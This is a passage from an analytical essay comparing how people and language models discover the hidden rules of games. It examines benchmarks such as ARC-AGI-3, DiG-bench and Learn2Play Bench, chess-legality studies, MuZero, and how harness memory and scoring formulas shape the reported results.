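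A later study, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021), suggests that people can learn a new game quickly without familiar pictures if they can still see separate objects. It tested 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each one. Every object was a plain block, and its colour varied at random from person to person. People still usually learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. They could assume that blocks of the same colour would behave alike, and they knew general facts about games, such as that there is nearly always exactly one way to win.

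The designers of ARC-AGI-3 banned recognisable pictures but kept objects. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, people were 2.4 times slower when they couldn't tell what the objects meant, and 4.3 times slower when the objects were hidden as well. ARC-AGI-3 therefore removes some of people's advantage but still lets them use their general idea of objects, which seems to help most. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies also acquire this idea first. Infants have a basic idea of objects by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about 18 to 24 months.

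Players also draw on what they have learned since infancy. In about a quarter of the games that Liu and colleagues analysed, people compared something on the screen with something they knew from outside the game. One player thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the *Mario* games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one. Language models with harnesses also used prior knowledge, making such comparisons in 22% of their successful games.

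People's expectations can mislead them in a new game. Dubey and colleagues made a tiny game containing a robot, a princess and several invisible rewards. Every human player assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How much the comparison with people proves

People can discover the hidden rules of a simple game in minutes, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a machine that supposedly learns as well as a person. This is a good reason to use hidden-rule tests, but it does not establish that intelligence consists of finding rules. The researchers did not set out to test whether the people who found rules fastest were also better at other kinds of reasoning. Studies of chess have tested for a similar link, though the one they found was weak.

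The results for players who were told the rules count against the stronger claim that a tester who explains the rules has already done the part that requires intelligence. Collins and colleagues' participants were given every rule and still had to judge who was likely to win and choose among dozens of moves. Most of them reasoned sensibly but not very deeply.

The Frostbite manual and the disguised versions of Dubey and colleagues' game both show that players of similar ability can get very different results because of what they know at the start. This supports the objection that hidden rules spoil a test of intelligence. But most players who weren't told the rules caught up quickly when the game gave them useful clues and enough time, so the objection applies mainly to short tests, tests that penalise every early move, and comparisons between players with very different experience. A language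 model and an adult from San Francisco differ in experience far more than any two groups of people in these studies.

The evidence for chess as a measure of intelligence is mixed. It confirms that people can plan in a game they have never played as soon as they know its rules. But beginners can manage by looking one move ahead and using a few rules of thumb, and a chess rating mostly reflects what players learn after that stage. How quickly someone picks up a new board game is therefore a poor guide to how strong they will become at chess, and we shouldn't expect their chess rating to show how quickly they would learn a new game.

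## What changes when a system knows the rules

The Frostbite experiment measured how much a manual helped people. In August 2026, Battleday and colleagues published a similar comparison for a language model. As mentioned earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 DiG-bench games without the rules and 69 with them.

Each DiG-bench game is written as a short string of characters, often on a single line. Players choose one action at a time, usually from fewer than ten, and a game has between 1 and 16 levels. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goals, so a previously correct sequence becomes wrong.

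Many of the games include a practice area called "creative mode", which has its own, larger step limit. Its starting position usually differs from the real level's, so a player can't just copy a solution worked out there.

For the runs with rules, the researchers added a short description of how the game works and what counts as winning, but no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini then almost stopped using creative mode, as one would expect, since it no longer had to work out the rules. It won 51 of the 52 games it had lost without the rules, and in the other it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two.

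The researchers tested only Gemini with the rules. They ran most models only once on each game. Where Gemini had several tries at a game, this comparison counts the game as won if any try succeeded. The researchers also stopped runs that became too expensive and scored them as losses, but that happened to only four Gemini runs, so it can't explain much of the 51-game gap.

The description revealed both what the moves do and what counts as winning, so the results don't show which of these Gemini had been missing. A tester could find out by describing only what the moves do in some runs and only the goal in others.

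The researchers recruited players through personal and professional networks, academics and puzzle-solving communities, so the people who beat the 70 games between them were not a cross-section of the public. The researchers used them only to confirm that people could win. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, a newsletter about AI research, contrasts models' 20% success rate on the hardest tier of games with the 100% that "individual humans" achieved, and guesses that models will reach human parity by the middle of 2027. But the 100% is the players' result as a group, and the researchers don't report how many games a typical person won. The models as a group, counting the best one for each game, get 57 out of 70. The hardest tier also makes models look especially weak, because the designers sorted the games into tiers by how difficult they were for models.

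### Separating finding the rules from using them

To win a game without being told its rules, a player normally has to find them and then play well enough to win. The simplest way to separate the two is

P(win untold) = P(find the rules) × P(win once the rules are known)

Gemini won 69 of 70 games (98.6%) when it was given the rules and 18 of 70 (25.7%) when it wasn't. Assuming it wins at the first rate whenever it knows the rules, dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of games in which it apparently found them, about 26%. With only 70 games, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 17% to 38%.

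This calculation assumes that nobody wins without finding the rules, which is doubtful, since ARC Prize saw models complete levels of its games that they had not understood. A fuller version is

P(win untold) = F × W + (1 − F) × L

where F is the chance of finding the rules, W is the chance of winning once they are known, and L is the chance of winning without them. If L is 10%, Gemini's results imply that it found the rules in only about 18% of the games.

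Leaving out L gives absurd results for weak players. Qwen3.8-27B could hardly play the *Witness* games even with a rule card. It scored 10.1 with the card and about 9.1 without it. Treating these scores as win rates and dividing the second by the first would suggest that the model found the rules 90% of the time.

Gemini may also have found the rules more than 26% of the time, since it could find them and still lose. By the time a player discovers the rules, it has used up steps and perhaps lives, and it may understand the rules only partly. The researchers also had the impression that Gemini played worse as the record of its past moves grew longer. If Gemini won only 60% of the games whose rules it found, it must have found them in about 43% of games.

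Averages can also mislead, because the formula applies to one game at a time. If half the games in a benchmark have obvious rules but are hard to win (F = 1, W = 0.2), and the other half have obscure rules but are easy to win (F = 0.2, W = 1), a model would win 20% of them. But F and W both average 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 36%. This problem hardly affects Gemini's result on DiG-bench, because Gemini won almost every game once it had the rules.

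Nobody has published results for Claude Opus 5 playing with the rules provided, but it won 50 games without being given them. If it never won without finding the rules, it must have found them in at least those 50 games, or 71% of the total. Its lead over Gemini probably comes almost entirely from finding the rules more often, since Gemini had little trouble using them.

### Why both sides can claim the result

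People who think hidden rules spoil a test can point out that the same Gemini model won either 26% or 99% of the games, depending on a short piece of text. Someone who had seen only the lower result, 18 wins, might have wrongly concluded that it couldn't plan well enough for these games.

People who think working out the rules is the real test can reply that the version with rules is nearly useless for comparing strong models, because Gemini already scores close to perfect on it. Without the rules, Opus 5 leads Gemini by 32 games.

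The experiment gives unusually clear evidence that DiG-bench overwhelmingly tested Gemini's ability to discover how a game works and what wins it. The experiment doesn't show that this ability is intelligence.

Battleday and colleagues set out to isolate discovery, and they made games that were easy for Gemini once it understood them. In chess, most of the difficulty comes after a player has learned the rules, so the result does not show that explaining a game always removes the hard part.

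### Knowing the rules of chess and applying them

Language models make legal chess moves less reliably than their knowledge of the game would suggest. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. The prompt gave each position in a standard notation and stated that an illegal move would count as a failure, but it did not explain the rules or list the legal moves.

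The positions came in three equal groups. The familiar ones had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To make the near-familiar ones, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the standard starting position and discarded any position that was in the database. For the random ones, they scattered a king and up to ten other pieces for each side across the board.

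To measure the quality of a move, they used a chess program to estimate how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, and illegal moves were also scored as a loss of 1,000.

| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal moves: familiar / near-familiar / random | Average loss: familiar / near-familiar / random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (no setting) | 62.8% / 82.4% / 95.8% | 648 / 893 / 989 |
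| GPT-4o (no setting) | 14.4% / 28.0% / 67.6% | 175 / 514 / 849 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.0% / 21.0% / 65.0% | 56 / 441 / 838 |
| GPT-5 (moderate) | 0% / 0% / 12.4% | 9 / 70 / 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal) | 0.2% / 8.2% / 51.6% | 14 / 207 / 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (extended thinking off) | 2.2% / 17.0% / 72.0% | 35 / 434 / 830 |

The figures for OpenAI's models are based on a different move notation from those for Gemini and Claude, so small differences between companies mean little. Every model broke the rules most often on the random boards, even though the rules are the same in every position.

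Most of these models ran with little or no reasoning, so the table mainly shows what they answer when they can't work through a position. When GPT-5 could reason for longer, at the moderate setting, its rate of illegal moves on random positions fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. It used about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on each random position, five times as many as on a familiar one.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. They point out, among other reasons, that extra reasoning raised the ratio of GPT-5's loss on random positions to its loss on familiar ones from about 16 to 25. This is weak evidence, because the ratio rose only as GPT-5 became nearly faultless on familiar positions. In the table, the difference between the two losses shrinks from about 780 to about 280.

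The random positions are also harder because the player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. Check makes most moves illegal, whether or not the position is familiar. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not. Check does not explain all the illegal moves, however, because GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% on near-familiar positions to 51.7% on random ones when it was not in check.

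Another problem is that a length limit cut off 200 of Claude's 500 answers on random positions, and the researchers counted any answer without a legal move as illegal. The rate of illegal answers was 72.0% overall but 54.3% among the 300 that were not cut off.

No people took the test, so nobody knows how often they would make mistakes on the same boards. Pleiss and colleagues expect people to slow down but not break more rules. They cite a study in which players spotted double checks with an error rate below 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation. That task was easier than finding a legal move on a board full of scattered pieces.

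In an older experiment, reported in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did tell a model about a change to chess. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether short sequences of opening moves were legal, both in ordinary chess and in a version where the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Half the sequences were legal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess and 53.6% in the swapped version. It could barely apply the change, even though it answered correctly every time it was asked where the knights and bishops started.

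Wu and colleagues found that, on most of their tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under changed ones, which gives some support to using familiar tasks as tests. Chess fit this pattern poorly. GPT-4 led the next-best models by more than 27 percentage points in ordinary chess, but all the models scored close to chance in the changed version.

Examples can help when a stated rule is not enough. In another of the tasks, GPT-4 had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. It got 38.6% right from the instruction alone and 88.4% after seeing sixteen worked examples. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the results for GPT-5 suggest that models that reason longer apply rules much more reliably. But the experiment shows why a tester can't assume that a player who has read the rules, or can even repeat them, can use them.

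### AlphaZero and MuZero

Language models learn an unknown amount of chess from their training text, which makes it hard to say what knowing the rules adds. Two programs from the AI company DeepMind avoid this problem because they learned by playing against themselves. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, Go and shogi, while its successor MuZero had to learn a substitute for most of them.

AlphaZero looked ahead by simulating sequences of moves. It used the rules to determine the board position after each simulated move, which moves were legal there, and whether the game had ended. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses of the rules with predictions that MuZero learned to make.

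MuZero turns the board into a set of numbers. It then combines these numbers with an imagined move to produce a new set, which represents the situation after that move. It uses each set to predict which moves are promising and who will win. Repeating these steps lets it look many moves ahead without consulting the rules.

Training adjusts MuZero's predictions to match the results of its games and the moves its look-ahead search favoured. The numbers it uses to represent a position don't have to describe a board with pieces on it, so MuZero could play superbly without containing anything a person would recognise as the rule for moving a bishop.

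MuZero received some information about the rules of the games it played, although Schrittwieser and colleagues say that it matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". Before each real move, it received a list of the legal moves, but it had no such list for the positions it simulated while planning. At the end of each game, it received the result. In chess it also received the last 100 board positions, which it needed to predict draws correctly, and a format for describing moves that included the pieces a pawn can turn into. It was in much the same position as a chess newcomer with a printed list of legal moves, except that it could play far more games.

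The researchers trained MuZero on a million batches of 2,048 positions for each board game. They used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and kept the latest million games in memory for training. They do not report the total number of games.

MuZero also had to learn how the game worked when it played Atari video games. It used 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. People in the Atari experiments described earlier usually needed no more than 15 minutes to reach the level of a professional games tester. MuZero ended up far above that level in most games, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points.

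A player without the rules can become as strong as one who started with them, at least if it has a list of legal moves and an enormous amount of practice. Their final chess ratings would not show which one had known the rules. Chollet's definition of intelligence would distinguish them better because it accounts for the experience a system needs to acquire a skill. The published chart compares MuZero's progress with the strength of a fully trained AlphaZero, so it doesn't show how much extra play MuZero needed to make up for the missing rules.

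### Learning hidden rules over repeated attempts

Language models can play a game several times and use what they learned on earlier attempts, without further training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 20 new text games. The player knows the goal and the available actions but not the rules that determine success, some of which defy common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not.

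Players had ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible result. They measured learning by subtracting the average score on the first few attempts from the average on the last few. These are some of the results, with all the models running in the same harness.

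| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Opus 5.5 scored highest of these models, but Qwen improved most, so the ranking depends on what the tester wants to know. A high score can reflect good first guesses, and a large gain is easier for a model that starts badly, so neither number alone is enough to tell which model learns best.

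Li and colleagues checked that the improvement came from experience by running some models with no memory of earlier attempts. Opus 5 then got slightly worse over time, losing 5.1 points, whereas it gained 11.4 points in the same kind of simple harness with a full record of its earlier attempts.

They also report that the top human players beat every model. But the top player on each game is whichever of 21 to 30 students did best on it, so it is a different person from game to game. A model's best score is an average over repeated runs. The average student had a lower best score than every model except GPT-5 Mini. The comparison was also not quite equal because the students could not use code, while some models wrote programs to work out the rules.

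Half the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the same rules. This helps distinguish a player who has learned a rule from one who has only memorised what worked. The researchers also ran these games without the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when everything stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. For Opus 5 the figures were 4.1 and 3.5, so more of what it learned seems to have carried over. In one game, GPT-5 Mini served a king the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three attempts, although the menu kept changing and the king sometimes refused the dish.

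Another benchmark gave a more pessimistic result a few months earlier. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure board game, and showed little sign of learning from experience, although they could take notes between attempts (Epoch AI, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*). The results may differ because of the games, the models or how the models kept notes. Success at learning the rules of short text games does not guarantee improvement at a long and complicated board game.

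The records from Learn2Play Bench also show that a player can adopt a false rule, which is worse than finding none. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Opus 5 tried to combine two high-level gems and failed. It concluded that it should never combine gems of that level, stopped looking for better recipes and kept repeating a plan that earned 426 of a possible 791 points. Part of DiG-bench's simple formula does not fit this case, because the false rule keeps the player from finding the true one, which is different from merely missing it.

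Finding the right rules did not always lead to good play. In a game about running a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly noted which guests must not have adjacent rooms and which rooms were unsafe for certain guests. But it gave each new arrival any room that was safe at the time, and had no safe room left for the last one. On its next attempt, it saved rooms for the guests who would be hardest to place. Its score rose from 100 to 115, although the guest list had also changed.

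## How memory, presentation and scoring change a hidden-rule result

In Learn2Play Bench, Opus 5 improved over repeated attempts when it had a full record of the earlier ones, but not when it had no record. Memory can matter just as much within a single game. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize and OpenAI both ran the same model on it with different kinds of memory.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

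When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, with 0.43% and 0.18%. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

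These official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games. ARC Prize doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. The 25 public games don't count towards the official ranking.

In September, ARC Prize began reporting scores for both of the harnesses described earlier, starting with GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness carries forward only what the model writes in its replies. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features from the model's maker to keep the model's private reasoning and condense long conversations. The table gives the best published score with each harness. For the three later models, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the Provider Adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

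| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Provider Adapter, these models all score so close to the ceiling that their order means little, especially as ARC Prize normally bases a score on a single run. The standard harness still separates them. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but two points behind it with the Provider Adapter.

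The rise from 0.50% to 81.2% happened without the providers' memory features, so better memory can't fully explain the progress since March. The games are also still hard for some models. In October and November, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. All three had scored between 57% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which also leaves its rules unstated but doesn't let models explore by acting.

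### What the model was forgetting

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on two-dimensional puzzle games. They looked at its attempts and found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to two features of the official harness.

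The first concerns the private reasoning a model produces before it replies. On each turn, the model reasoned about the grid and what its objects might do, then chose a move. The harness passed the move to the game and kept the model's short visible reply, but discarded the reasoning. On the next turn, the model could see its earlier moves but not the plans or ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

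The second is that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, there is room for no more than 42 grids, and a single action can produce several if it sets off an animation. Liu and colleagues found that after a rule first affected the game, successful human players took about 91 actions on average to show that they understood it. A model that learned at that pace would have lost its first evidence of a rule well before it understood the rule.

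OpenAI changed both features. It kept the private reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start over. The published scores combine the two changes, so they don't show how much each one helped.

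The original harness carried the model's entire reply over to the next turn, as one sentence in the prompt explained, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have written its conclusions there. But OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages, and its own products keep those messages. The low score therefore partly measured whether the model would start recording its conclusions in its replies after reading that one sentence.

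GPT-6 Astra made much better use of its replies. According to ARC Prize, the model invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the controls were, how long each moving part was and what to do next. One of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each pair is a colour. It still did far better when it didn't have to depend on notes.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
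|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on its reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score, presumably because the model could build on earlier reasoning instead of repeating it. At maximum effort, the test cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $17,000 with the Provider Adapter.

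Oddly, the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into the private messages, which the harness throws away.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same memory features that GPT-6 Astra had when it scored 99.9%, so most of the gap of about 60 points must come from differences between the models. The harness, the software around the model, certainly made a large difference too, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates its role by treating the 99.9% as its product.

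That comparison is rough because the two models played different games. ARC Prize has also contradicted itself about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the older description. Whichever description is right, the difference in difficulty is far too small to explain a 60-point gap.

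### Which harnesses are fair

The Decoder reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI's experiment by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use. He acknowledged that companies might not compete on equal terms, because their settings differ, but he thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

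This was a change from the launch, when ARC Prize planned to report official scores from only one minimal set-up. Its main argument for this was that people can put their own intelligence into a harness. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

In a more realistic example, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write programs to search the record of its past actions. They looked at three of the public games while building it, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

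*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that models can read the grids well enough, so the format of the games did not hold them back. That follows for tr87, but a model could still have trouble seeing what was happening in bp35. The paper also concludes that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games and are therefore a poor way to measure progress. The result for bp35 supports this, but tr87 was also unfamiliar to the people who built the harness.

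The Duke harness mainly provided a better memory, which is useful in almost any long game. The same researchers later developed the idea into PRO-LONG, which gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. According to Faisal, they won first place for it in the paper track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. At the launch, ARC Prize had treated game strategies and memory aids as the same kind of outside assistance. Chollet's later rule separates them, which makes more sense because a strategy gives the model information about the game that it was supposed to discover, while a record of its own moves does not.

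*ARC-AGI-3* had predicted part of this development, namely that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had.

ARC Prize also justifies its standard harness by comparing a model with a person who walks into the testing centre without preparation. On memory, this comparison supports using the Provider Adapter, because the human players weren't made to forget their thoughts after each move. However, they had no scratch pad, code interpreter or exact record of earlier screens, so a model with either harness has some advantages over them.

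ARC Prize now says that the two harnesses have different purposes. The standard one compares models through the same interface, and the Provider Adapter tests how well each model plays with the features its maker designed for it. Both tests are reasonable, but a common interface does not guarantee equal treatment. The Decoder describes a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. Even with identical connections, a minimal harness favors models that write their reasoning in their replies over models trained to keep it hidden.

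Agent systems built by outside developers can raise scores further. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is a score on the public games, but the 30% appears to be the official score on the semi-private games, so the two scores may come from different tests.

Systems of this kind can also do well on games that their developers haven't seen. ARC Prize's competition uses private games, and entrants' programs must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. The model tested its ideas a few moves at a time, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files that it could still read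 after it lost access to the earlier conversation.

Battleday and colleagues found no such benefit on the hardest DiG-bench games. Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better here than Opus 5 with a basic harness. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve with agent systems either. The systems may add little to a model's ability to discover rules. But they also had much less forgetting to fix, because the basic DiG-bench harness already preserved each model's reasoning where it could, and the games are short enough that it rarely had to delete any history.

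### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

Memory affects how well a model plays, but the scoring formula determines what that play is worth. For each level that an AI system finishes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline, h, by the number the system used, a. It then squares the result:

level score = (h / a)², with a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on:

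game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

S₁ is the score for level 1 and n is the number of levels. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the player finished. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels (the real ones have at least six) and a model finishes the first four.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Efficiency (h / a) | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
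|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the model scores 16.7%. It would have scored 80% if the tester had only counted levels, 66.7% with the weights but no penalty for extra moves, and 30% if the formula had not squared the efficiency. A reader who sees only the 16.7% could easily conclude that the model had hardly understood the game.

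ARC Prize squares the efficiency because it thinks half marks would be too generous for a player who needs twice as many actions as a person. It gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes get through the early ones by luck. Both choices are defensible, but they make low scores hard to interpret. A score of 4% on a level means the model finished it with five times as many actions as the baseline, which is very different from failing to finish it.

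The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the one above because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32. However, the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's current documentation also limits a level's score to 1.15.

The difference affects how far a fast player can make up for one slow level. If a player earns the maximum on the first four of five levels, a limit of 1.15 lets it use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still get 100% for the game. The printed formula lets it use about 68% more. Under either version, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level, as ARC Prize says it does.

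The scoring gives little credit for beating human play. A player reaches the maximum level score with about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and with the Provider Adapter, averaged 51.7% fewer, and most of that lead doesn't affect its score. The forum user momom2 makes this point, but also complains that the scoring penalizes anything worse than human play, so that it is close to a yes-or-no measure. That is exaggerated, because a model at half of human efficiency still gets a quarter of the marks.

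To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that was slow to understand a game but would have played it well afterwards could lose most of its score this way. Players must finish each level to reach the next, so a model stopped on level 2 of five also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 80% of the weight. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible because a model that finished a level so slowly would earn at most 4% for it, but that reasoning covers only the level on which the model is stopped.

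### The human baseline

ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best person on each level. On 14 April 2026, it changed the baseline to the median person and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). One reason was that luck could decide who came second.

If four people finish a level in 20, 30, 45 and 60 actions, the old baseline is the second-best result, 30. The new baseline is the median, which is 45 because ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results when the number of players is even. A model that takes 60 actions would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. If only two or three people finish a level, the second-best result is also the median, so the baseline stays the same. This applies to the last level of bp35, which only two people finished.

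ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at half a percentage point for people and AI. That is small compared with a typical person's score, but about equal to the best model's entire score at launch.

The median leaves out everyone who gave up or ran out of time on the level, so an ordinary player usually does worse than the baseline. OpenAI used the published records of human games to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in showing that people don't score 100%, but the estimate is plausible because people failed to finish more than half of the public games they tried.

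GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was about 80% of the average tester's score. With the official harness, its score was only about 28% of that average. Someone who had read only that humans can solve 100% of the games would take the 38.3% to mean that the model was a little over a third as good as a person.

Neither the people nor the models knew the scoring formula, and the models don't see their score during play. Some people still guessed that efficiency mattered, although ARC Prize paid them no bonus for saving moves. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions people who restarted a level they had already worked out so they could complete it in fewer actions.

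Leaving the number of actions out of the prompt does not seem to have hurt GPT-6 Astra. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although nobody had asked it to. A weaker model might use fewer actions if its prompt mentioned them, but there is no way to tell from the official scores how many fewer.

### Five ARC-AGI-3 games as text

People see the ARC-AGI-3 games as coloured pictures, while models receive a 64 by 64 grid of numbers. To find out how much of the difficulty comes from the grid, Battleday and colleagues wrote text versions of five public games, using the short-string format of DiG-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games when the benchmark launched, finished every level of all five.

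Gemini also needed about as many steps per level as people. The medians were 24 for Gemini and 23 for people, although Gemini's average was lower, at 29 compared with 47. These figures use the best human attempt and the best Gemini attempt at each game, so they do not describe a typical player.

Battleday and colleagues call the comparison crude. They changed more than how Gemini saw the board, so the result doesn't show that it could already work out the rules and had only been struggling to see the board. Their harness preserved Gemini's reasoning between moves and gave it the full history of the game, and in some runs it used PRO-LONG. They also told Gemini in the prompt that it would have to figure out the rules. The new games may also have been easier, because some of the original puzzles depend on two-dimensional space and have no exact equivalent in a line of text.

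A cleaner experiment would test Gemini on the original grids and the text versions, each with and without its earlier reasoning. If Gemini did well on the grids once it had that reasoning, the grids were not the main problem, but if it did well on the text even without the reasoning, they probably were.

Presentation would still be hard to separate completely from memory, because a large grid uses up memory. The 175,000 characters that hold at most 42 grids would hold 3,500 observations of 50 characters each. Rewriting a game as a short string therefore fits many more past observations into the model's memory, even if the tester doesn't change the memory settings.

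GPT-6 Astra later got almost everything right on the original grid format when it could keep its reasoning, so the format doesn't prevent a strong model from playing well. The format may still have been a serious obstacle for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which early conclusions survived

In the spring, ARC Prize investigated why the models were failing. Its staff collected 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the public games and wrote a correct strategy for each game. They used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with these strategies, then checked the findings by hand. The normal test did not show GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize studied that model in a separate mode that encouraged explanations.

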